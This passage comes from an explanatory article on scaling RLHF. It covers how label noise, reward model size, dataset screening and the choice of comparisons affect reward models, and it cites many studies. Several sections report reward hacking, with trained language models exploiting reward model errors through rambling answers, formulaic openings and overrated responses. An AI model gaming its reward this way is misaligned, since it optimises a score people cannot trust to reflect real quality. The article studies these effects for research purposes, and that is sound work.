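With perfect labels, √(log M) also fitted well for the larger reward models, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. Returns therefore diminished at every size tested, even without label errors. Adaptation can't explain the result either, because the 70-billion-parameter model applied the same standard throughout.

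The experiment can't show which slow curve is right. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) and log M fit about equally well. For the larger ones, √(log M) fit slightly better when labels were perfect. The difference would matter more with a much larger dataset. Going from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons would add 85% of the gain seen between 600 and 300,000 if √(log M) is right, and 111% if log M is right. Each fit also had a free starting level and slope, so it tested the shape of the curve, not the predicted 40% increase.

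### What the fit leaves open

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset from two prompts to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt throughout. The curve therefore shows the value of adding prompts when the number of comparisons per prompt is fixed. Spreading the same 300,000 comparisons over 30,000 prompts, with ten for each, might have produced a different curve.

The experiment also differs from the theory, in which a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it. The reward models scored responses to new prompts, so their success depended on generalising from the responses in their training comparisons. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, but the experiment does not measure p. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for rarity as its cause.

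The limited size of the reward models may also have contributed. Even the largest had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the model that supplied the labels. The theory shows that returns would diminish even if size weren't a limit, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it was.

True rewards were not quite normally distributed either. For all four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side. Excellent responses may therefore be even rarer than a normal distribution implies, though four prompts are a small sample. The researchers did not use human labels or train a language model on the resulting scores. They also fixed the pairs in advance, so the results don't cover methods that choose each comparison based on earlier answers.

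### What random errors cost

Real labels contain errors, and how much these matter depends on where they fall. Suppose A is slightly better than B, with a utility difference of d. As in the earlier calculation, a person chooses A with a probability of about 0.5 + d/4. If someone then flips a share r of all labels at random, the probability falls to

0.5 + (1 − 2r) × d/4

The flips shrink the difference measured from the labels to 1 − 2r times its original size. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, so each label carries only (1 − 2r)² times as much information as it would without the flips.

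| Labels flipped at random | Information left | Comparisons needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 36% | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 16% | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 4% | 25 times as many |

Diminishing returns limit the effect of these losses. With 30% of labels flipped, 300,000 comparisons are about as informative as 48,000 clean ones. If the gain from training were proportional to √(log M), the flipped labels would reduce it by only about 8%. For the same reason, removing random errors from a large dataset may bring little improvement.

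Errors do even less damage when they fall on close pairs. Suppose half of the pairs are so close that 50% of their labels are wrong, while the other half are clear and only 10% are wrong. The overall error rate is 30%. Labels on the close pairs carry no information about which response is better, but labels on the clear pairs keep 64% of the information they would have without errors, so the average is 32%. If the same number of errors were spread evenly across all pairs, 16% would remain. The close pairs also matter least, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy condition, a label was wrong 45% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.2, but only 5% of the time when they differed by 3. This helps explain how the trend survived when a third of the labels had changed.

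In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the result. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Shen and colleagues describe the datasets as extremely robust to noise.

That description makes the result look better than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave an accuracy of about 55%, and the model would lose about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% would leave 66.5%, a much smaller loss.

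Shen and colleagues also found that flipping labels pushed the predicted probabilities towards 50%, as the formula above implies. With 30% of labels flipped, a response that people choose 95% of the time appears to win 68% of the time, and one chosen 60% of the time appears to win 54% of the time. Both stay above 50%, so a reward model with enough data can still rank them correctly. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, so it can stay the same even when the model becomes much less confident.

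Errors in the test labels can also make progress appear to stop. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, two researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better summary with probability c. Two of them then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which equals 73% when c is about 84%. A perfect reward model would therefore match one researcher's choices only about 84% of the time, and measured accuracy would level off there.

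### Errors with a direction

The (1 − 2r)² rule assumes that errors are unrelated to the content of the responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, found signs of more systematic errors in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged the scores. For about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected response had the higher average score, even though the models had trained on those labels.

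Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how strongly the scores supported the label, and trained a new reward model on each tenth separately. Training on either of the two lowest tenths gave accuracy below 50%, worse than guessing. The next two gave about 50%, so the model learned almost nothing from nearly tied pairs. The other six gave higher accuracy, but the tenth with the clearest preferences was not the best.

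These results are partly circular. The scores came from models that had learned the majority pattern in the dataset, so the lowest tenths consist of labels that contradict it. A model trained only on those labels will learn something like the reverse, whether the labels are mistakes or a minority's sincere preferences. Wang and colleagues separately asked GPT-4 to label validation pairs, and it agreed with the human label 16% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 96% in the highest. This makes it more likely that the low-scoring labels are mistakes, but GPT-4 also has biases and may share the majority's taste.

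Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings reflect no settled preference. In one dataset, the same person rated an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, although this figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

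Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, and called the rater inconsistent if the variation within themes was relatively high.

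One simulation repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The published figure of 18.6% is close to the sum of these percentages, so it may combine the two comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11.3% of prompts, not 18.6%.

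It is also unclear how much of the change came from removing noise. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift in the ratings can reverse a majority, so two random halves of the raters would probably disagree about some of them too. The measure of inconsistency is also flawed, because the prompts within a theme range from harmless to dangerous and a careful rater should give them very different scores. Someone who rates every mention of self-harm at 90 would count as more consistent than someone who distinguishes a request for help from a request for instructions.

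This may explain the direction of the effect. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points. If the less consistent half had only made random errors, the two averages should have been about the same. Inattention may have biased their ratings, or they may be drawing distinctions that the more consistent raters ignore. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

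Li and colleagues instead attribute the disagreement to people's values and experiences. For example, people who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings. Safety models also predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual people, which suggests that predicting a single score for everyone limits the models. But the evidence for stable differences between groups is modest. Demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Researchers could measure how much of the remaining variation is noise by asking each person about the same prompt twice, as in the method of Saravanan and colleagues.

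Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such repeats into data collection. In their example, 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, and 500 repeats add $250. With five raters, that is 100 repeats each. If a rater gives the same answer in 80 of 100 repeats, the standard error is four percentage points, small enough to distinguish that rater from someone who guesses. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20, the standard error is nine points, so only very unreliable raters would stand out.

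### Screening and careful labelling

Developers can also screen comparisons after collecting them. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". They kept the three most similar answers for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

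Keeping the three closest of five answers would raise agreement even if everyone had guessed, so the rise does not show that the remaining labels are more accurate. The more useful result is that a reward model trained on fewer than 7,000 of these pairs ranked first among more than 140 on the benchmark RewardBench in October 2024. Screening was only one reason for that ranking, since the reward model also started from a capable 70-billion-parameter language model, and different ways of training on the same comparisons gave scores from 91.5 to 94.1.

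Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared screened and unscreened data on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People checked a small portion, and language models used those examples to label more. Reward models then filtered the rest automatically. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unscreened pairs did not raise the reward model above its starting score, while adding screened pairs kept improving it. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 of the screened pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

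Part of the improvement came from correcting labels that were wrong more often than right. Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs that the screening had rejected and added those pairs to the training data, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversal helps when more than half of the labels are wrong, at least by the standard of the benchmarks. Reversing random labels would only have produced more random labels. But language models and reward models did most of the screening, and one of the benchmarks relies mainly on GPT-4's labels, so some of the gain may reflect agreement between AI systems.

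Liu and colleagues also measured how much careful human labelling adds. Annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and each condition started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Average score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and guidance on how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
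| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from quick labelling could therefore be due to the choice of pairs, but the gain of 3.2 from careful labelling is too large for that. Careful labelling takes longer per comparison, and the figures don't show whether spending the same money on more quick labels would have achieved less. But since quick labels added so little, a smaller number of well-checked ones may be a better use of the money.

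### When a larger model or more data helps

If a reward model is too small, progress should resume when developers enlarge it. Stiennon and colleagues' gain of 1.8% per doubling is some evidence of this. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, repeated the test with far more data. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using visitors' votes to decide which answer was better. The effect of more data depended on the kind of test:

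| What the reward model had to recognise | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|
| Responses with planted errors, or well-written ones that miss the point | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
| Correct answers in mathematics, coding and factual questions | No improvement at 1.5 billion parameters, some at 7 billion, consistent improvement at 72 billion |
| Responses that people or GPT-4 preferred | Little or no improvement at any size |

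The tests with correct answers give clear evidence that model size can limit the gains from more data. On some of the harder tests, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with more data while the 72-billion-parameter model improved. A developer who had tried only the smaller models might have concluded that more forum data would not help.

Size alone can't explain the lack of progress on people's preferences, since the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models performed about equally well on them. Style may be one reason. Early in training, the models relied heavily on answer length. Accuracy reached 82% almost at once and stayed there when the better answer was longer, but it started at 57% and rose slowly with more training data when the better answer was shorter. The models thus became less biased towards long answers, but many people in Chatbot Arena favour long, heavily formatted responses.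 A reward model that learns to ignore length may therefore score lower on their choices while getting better at judging content.

Wang and colleagues tested this by adjusting the scores for length and formatting. The largest model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the two sets of human preferences, so style had hidden some of the benefit of size. More training data still brought no improvement. Noise in people's choices could partly explain this, as could other differences between what StackExchange voters reward and what the people in the tests prefer. More votes from the same site would not remove those differences.

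The forum data was more useful as preparation for training on other preferences. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three smaller datasets, with and without first training them on the StackExchange data, and tested whether the models could recognise correct answers to mathematics problems.

| Pairs in the second dataset | Accuracy without forum data | Accuracy with forum data | Gain, in percentage points |
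|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 69.9% | 77.2% | 7.2 |
| 100,000 | 72.8% | 78.2% | 5.4 |
| 800,000 | 79.4% | 83.0% | 3.7 |

The same 15 million forum pairs added about half as much when the second dataset was the largest of the three, with 800,000 comparisons. Size may not be the only reason, because the datasets also differ in content and labelling. Even with the largest dataset, the forum data still improved this result, but on a few of the other tests it made no difference or made results slightly worse.

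## Training a language model against a fixed reward model

Once developers have a reward model, they can keep training the language model against it without collecting more human feedback, so only the amount of optimisation varies. The reward model's score can keep rising while the quality of the responses, as people would judge it, levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

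### Two ways to use a reward model

The simplest method is best-of-n selection, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses. It requires no further training but still moves the distribution of responses away from the starting model's. Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 to the KL divergence, by the formula in the previous section.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With a KL penalty, the reward for a response is

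score − β × log(p/p₀)

where p is the response's probability under the trained model, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response 20 times as likely, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points. Averaged over the trained model's responses, the logarithm equals the KL divergence.

Both methods favour responses with high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model has made an error. If the errors were random noise, part of every gain would be real, as in the exoskeleton searches, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the responses become less like those in the training comparisons. For example, if the longer answer was usually better in those comparisons, but no answer exceeded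 300 words, the reward model may give its highest scores to rambling answers of 2,000 words.

### Where true quality peaks

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true rewards. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses without error. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against each smaller model, and measured the true reward of its responses.

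With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the average gain in true reward:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a reflects how much true reward the optimisation gains at first, and b reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that gain later. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses. The last column shows the gain with a perfect judge, calculated as in the previous section with a standard deviation of 1.

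| Responses (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain with the reward model | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 2.51 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.34 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 1.22 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 | 4.86 |

The first 100 responses bring 94% of the possible gain. From 100 to 10,000 responses, a developer would see an almost flat curve, even though much better responses are available and the reward model's score is still rising.

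One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The reward model, which had 12 million parameters, picked "A sponge" from ten responses. From 100 responses, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher score but a lower true reward. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only when results are averaged over many prompts.

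The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), but its formula cannot be right very close to the starting model, where the slope would be infinite. Its coefficients must be fitted separately, so the values in the example do not apply to it. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

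Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true reward peaked later and higher. Halving b in the example moves the peak to d = 5 and doubles the gain to 2.5. Reaching that peak with best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion responses, so in practice nobody would see the decline.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but using 8,000 different ones did. This fits Aouad and colleagues' result that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

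Using a larger language model and adding a KL penalty both had less effect than one might expect. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training against the same reward model than one with 1.2 billion, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it did not improve the true reward at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

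The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. But quality does not always decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as selection becomes stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports reward hacking on some datasets of problems with checkable answers and none on others.

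### Larger models and more samples

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more computation can keep improving the results of reinforcement learning. Its reward models learned from people's preferences and from labels marking answers to maths and programming problems as right or wrong. The table shows the average score of a 9-billion-parameter language model on five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge.

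| Responses sampled per prompt in training | 9-billion-parameter reward model | 32-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Most of the benefit of extra samples came between one and four responses per prompt, and Hou and colleagues recommend four to eight. Switching to the larger reward model at four samples added 1.2 points, while quadrupling the samples with the smaller model added 0.7. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in people's preferences.

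Scores on maths and programming tests also levelled off early in training after a quick rise, although the reward rose steadily as the model worked through a set of more than 200,000 prompts.

Larger language models gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a language model with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. The larger model may have had less room to improve on these tests, or the reward model may have been too weak to identify its better answers. Gains also shrank as the language model grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so a small reward model can't be the whole explanation.

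Best-of-n selection with the same reward models improved reasoning scores much more than training did. The reward models could still distinguish better answers than the trained model usually gave, so part of the shortfall must come from the training. The comparison favours best-of-n, though, because it generated several answers to each test question while the trained model gave only one.

### Five million extra prompts

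In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million prompts to an original set of one million. The smaller of their two language models, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 overall with either set. With the larger set, its test scores peaked around step 3,500 and then declined. The new prompts gave the model more to train on but contained no new human judgements, so this result does not show that more human feedback would have failed to help.

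Shen and colleagues attribute the bottleneck to reward hacking and a loss of variety in the responses. Their main reward model compared each response with a reference, which was either a known correct answer or the best of several responses from an earlier version of the language model. On about 90% of the new prompts, it rated the new response above the reference. The researchers read these responses and found that many were worse than the reference, and that the highest-scoring ones showed the most severe hacking.

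How long progress lasted depended on the kind of feedback:

| Source of the reward | Test scores improved until |
|---|---|
| Software that checks the answer, for example by running code | The end of training |
| Reward model with a known correct answer to compare against | About step 2,800 |
| Reward model without a correct answer | About step 2,100 |

One would expect this ordering if errors in the reward cause the plateau. But the three kinds of feedback covered different tasks, and some tasks may have had more room for improvement.

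Shen and colleagues tried two remedies. They kept only the 10% of new prompts on which the model had scored lowest, since these were less prone to reward hacking, and they began training with programming and maths before adding other tasks. Together, these raised the overall score by 1.1 points at both model sizes, and by 1.2 and 1.4 points on a harder test. Human evaluators' scores for the larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

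Selecting prompts accounted for 1.1 points of the larger model's 1.4-point gain on the harder test. In the smaller model, it kept performance rising from step 2,000 to step 4,000, where the original training had levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse. The remedies therefore delayed the plateau but did not make it possible to keep using more prompts. Shen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did only about as well as taking the best of five responses from the model before this training.

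### Why the responses become alike

During Shen and colleagues' training, the entropy of the responses, which measures how varied they are, fell continuously. Reinforcement learning depends on this variety. A common method samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the responses are nearly identical, their scores are too, and the model learns little.

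Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked this loss in a 35-billion-parameter model. They trained one version as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' judgements, and another as a short-story writer. By the end of training, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

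Training would reduce variety somewhat even with a perfect reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to p₀ × e^(score/β), where p₀ is the response's probability before training and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model uses two synonyms equally often and people prefer the first 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model puts their scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, apart. With β = 0.1, the first word becomes 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely as the second, so the model uses it 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that the majority's preference crowds out the minority's in the same way when people have conflicting values.

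*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research finding that raters also tend to prefer conventional responses, even among equally correct ones. An accurate reward model would learn that preference too. Some of the lost variety consists of bad answers, so losing it does no harm. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a finding that preference-tuned models keep more variety than others if one counts only high-quality responses.

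### Refreshing the reward model

If a reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, the obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the new responses and retrain it. Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough prediction of the benefit. If developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final true reward increases by

b × d × log k

Going from one round to four therefore adds as much as going from four to 16. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

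In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. Later rounds avoided the collapse, but the gains flattened after the third. The best method trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the language model from its original state each round. Models that continued from an overoptimised state often failed to recover.

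Pooling the comparisons gave later reward models more data and fresher data. Both seem to help, since a version that kept the amount of data constant also improved on the first round, but by less.

Refreshing the reward model can fail, as it did in Baldo and colleagues' experiment. They collected examples of the habits that had earned undeservedly high scores, made about 15,000 new pairs from them, and trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000. Training the language model against it again raised the score while quality rose and then fell, mostly through different habits. The new pairs were based on the old reward model's scores and a list of known faults, so this is a weaker test than collecting new judgements from the psychologists would have been.

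Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 responses and could add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. The counsellor's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84 with the penalties, compared with a peak of 3.69 and a final score of 3.39 without them. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, but two other judges gave similar results. The largest difference by far was on a scale that marks down repetitive and formulaic replies, which many of the penalties targeted.

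*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta updated its reward models with new human judgements over 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 56% to 58% of those in three later batches. A model retrained on all the data agreed with them on 74.2% of the last batch. Either the responses or the annotators' standards had changed, although Nie and colleagues say they kept the guidelines largely consistent.

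Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The exception was version 12, which lowered a measure of how much active users engaged by 2.9%, even though the reward model rated its responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, the highest rate of any release. Meta now aims to keep this rate below 65%. There was no clear plateau, as version 14 brought one of the largest gains. However, some of the progress came from new features such as image generation, and higher engagement does not mean that the chatbot was better for its users.

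### Is the reward model the limit?

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels had no errors and the standard never changed, so neither rater noise nor adaptation can explain the limit on true reward. Training against larger reward models produced higher true rewards, so the language model still had room to improve. More comparisons also raised the peak, so the limit depended on the amount of training data as well as the reward model's size.

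Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar pattern with larger reward models in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained story-writing models against language models that acted as judges. For a writer with 4 billion parameters, larger judges produced better results when they gave only a verdict, up to the largest size tested, 14 billion. When the judges reasoned before answering, larger writers peaked sooner, at about step 130 with 8 billion parameters and step 320 with 4 billion. Another language model from the same family scored the stories. A different judge did not clearly favor stories from either kind of training, so the comparison between kinds of judge is less certain.

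Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to whether a reward model has reached its limit. In Raychev and colleagues' study, a language model trained against a reward model with 79.2% accuracy wrote better than one trained against a later version with 82.3%. The errors that matter are on responses the language model will produce during training, and an old test set contains few such responses.

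A developer could start looking for the source of a plateau by having people compare responses from several stages of training, without knowing which stage each came from. If they prefer the earlier responses even though the reward model's score has kept rising, the reward model is at fault. If they see no difference, the developer can sample 64 responses per prompt from the latest model and have people compare the one the reward model scores highest with an ordinary one. If the top-scoring response is better, the reward model is still useful and the training method is more likely to be the limit, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment. If it is no better, people can search the 64 for a better response themselves. If they find one, the reward model has scored it too low. If they find none, this would suggest that there is little room for improvement or that the model's responses have lost variety,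 and repeating the search with the starting model's responses would help tell these apart.

These checks need reliable judgements. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against single annotators' choices, training appeared to raise accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8% to 71.0%.

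## Choosing which comparisons to ask for in language-model training

When a reward model stops improving, a developer can collect more comparisons of the same kind or change which responses people compare. Aouad and colleagues measured slow, roughly logarithmic gains for the first option, where the pairs are fixed in advance. Changing the pairs can improve the model much faster, though some methods of choosing them work no better than picking pairs at random.

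### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

In offline collection, the starting model writes all the responses and people label them before any training begins. In online collection, the current version of the model writes the responses, so people compare better ones as training proceeds.

Suppose the quality of the starting model's responses follows a normal distribution. Only 2.3% of them are more than two standard deviations above average, so about one random pair in 1,900 contains two responses that good. An offline dataset of such pairs therefore contains very little direct evidence about which of two excellent responses is better. If training raises the model's average by two standard deviations and the spread stays the same, a quarter of fresh pairs will contain two responses of that quality.

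Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combine online collection with a rule for choosing informative pairs. Their reward model has an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to it. Each network includes a random component that never changes, so the networks tend to agree only where the comparisons so far have settled the matter. The algorithm runs as follows:

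1. Take 64 new prompts and have the current language model write 16 responses to each.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt, have all 100 networks predict the chance that the rater will prefer the first response.
3. Ask the rater about the pair on which the predictions vary most.
4. Update the reward model and the 100 networks with the 64 answers.
5. Update the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, while keeping it close to a running average of its own recent versions.
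6. Repeat with new prompts.

Step 3 distinguishes uncertainty about which response is better from confidence that the two are equally good. If half the networks give the first response a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, asking for the comparison will help show which half is right. If all of them give it 50%, the average is the same, but they already agree that the responses are equally good. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

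Asghari and colleagues also changed step 5, because earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Those methods adjust each response by its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a response with a 70% chance gets +0.20 and its rival gets −0.20. Asghari and colleagues add a small constant to both. A constant of 0.02 would make the adjustments +0.22 and −0.18. This change prevented the decline and worked better than learning more slowly or returning to an earlier version of the model. The decline therefore came at least partly from the training rule, and more feedback alone might not have fixed it.

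### Tenfold savings measured, a thousandfold projected

The method builds on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which kept the language model fixed and improved only the reward model used to choose among its responses. Both experiments simulated human raters with larger reward models trained on human feedback.

| | 2024 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
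| Language model | Gemini Nano, unchanged | Gemma with 9 billion parameters, updated throughout |
| Simulated rater | Based on Gemini Pro | Based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Baseline | Random pairs from the same model | Offline RLHF |
| Measured saving | About a tenth of the baseline's 30,000 comparisons | Fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the baseline's 200,000 |
| Projected saving | Possibly several orders of magnitude with billions of comparisons | 1 million comparisons would match 1 billion |

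All the curves in the 2024 experiment flattened. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity, since only a small network on top of a frozen language model could learn from the feedback. Two other design choices may have contributed. The software trained on only the latest 3,200 comparisons, and it picked each final response from 100 that the unchanged language model had written, so even a perfect reward model could not have done better than the best of those 100.

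The 2026 experiment let the language model change and trained the whole reward model. Its tenfold saving came from fresh responses, the new training rule and the choice of pairs together. An intermediate version, which updated online but chose pairs at random, also beat offline RLHF, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the saving.

The thousandfold figure comes from extending two fitted curves of the form

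win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The win rate is the average chance that the rater prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. This formula always approaches 100%, so the projection assumes that neither method will reach a plateau below that. It also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 comparisons in the experiment. If the online method levelled off first, the saving would be smaller than projected. If offline RLHF levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of offline comparisons would match the online result.

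In each experiment, the same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the results. The win rates therefore show how efficiently the software learned that rater's preferences, but learning the rater's errors would also count as improvement. This makes the tenfold savings good evidence about learning from a consistent statistical model of people, but weaker evidence about learning from people directly.

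### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested the choice of pairs separately. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In both conditions, the current model wrote the responses and AI judges labelled them. One condition used randomly chosen pairs, while the other selected prompts with highly varied responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality.

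Across models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, active selection brought no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when the goal was to make responses less harmful. That model's average score on general benchmarks hardly changed with active selection, but with random pairs it fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, with large differences between runs.

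This result does not contradict the tenfold saving. In Oh and colleagues' study, both conditions already benefited from fresh responses, and the selection rule did not estimate how uncertain the reward was. They tested only one selection rule and no large models.

The best rule for choosing comparisons also depends on what they will be used to train. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models respond to each prompt and used different rules to choose which two responses an AI judge would compare. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on these comparisons, once as a chatbot and once as a reward model. The table shows the benchmark gains in percentage points.

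| Pair chosen | Gain as a chatbot | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that may each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible difference | 12.0 | 33.9 |
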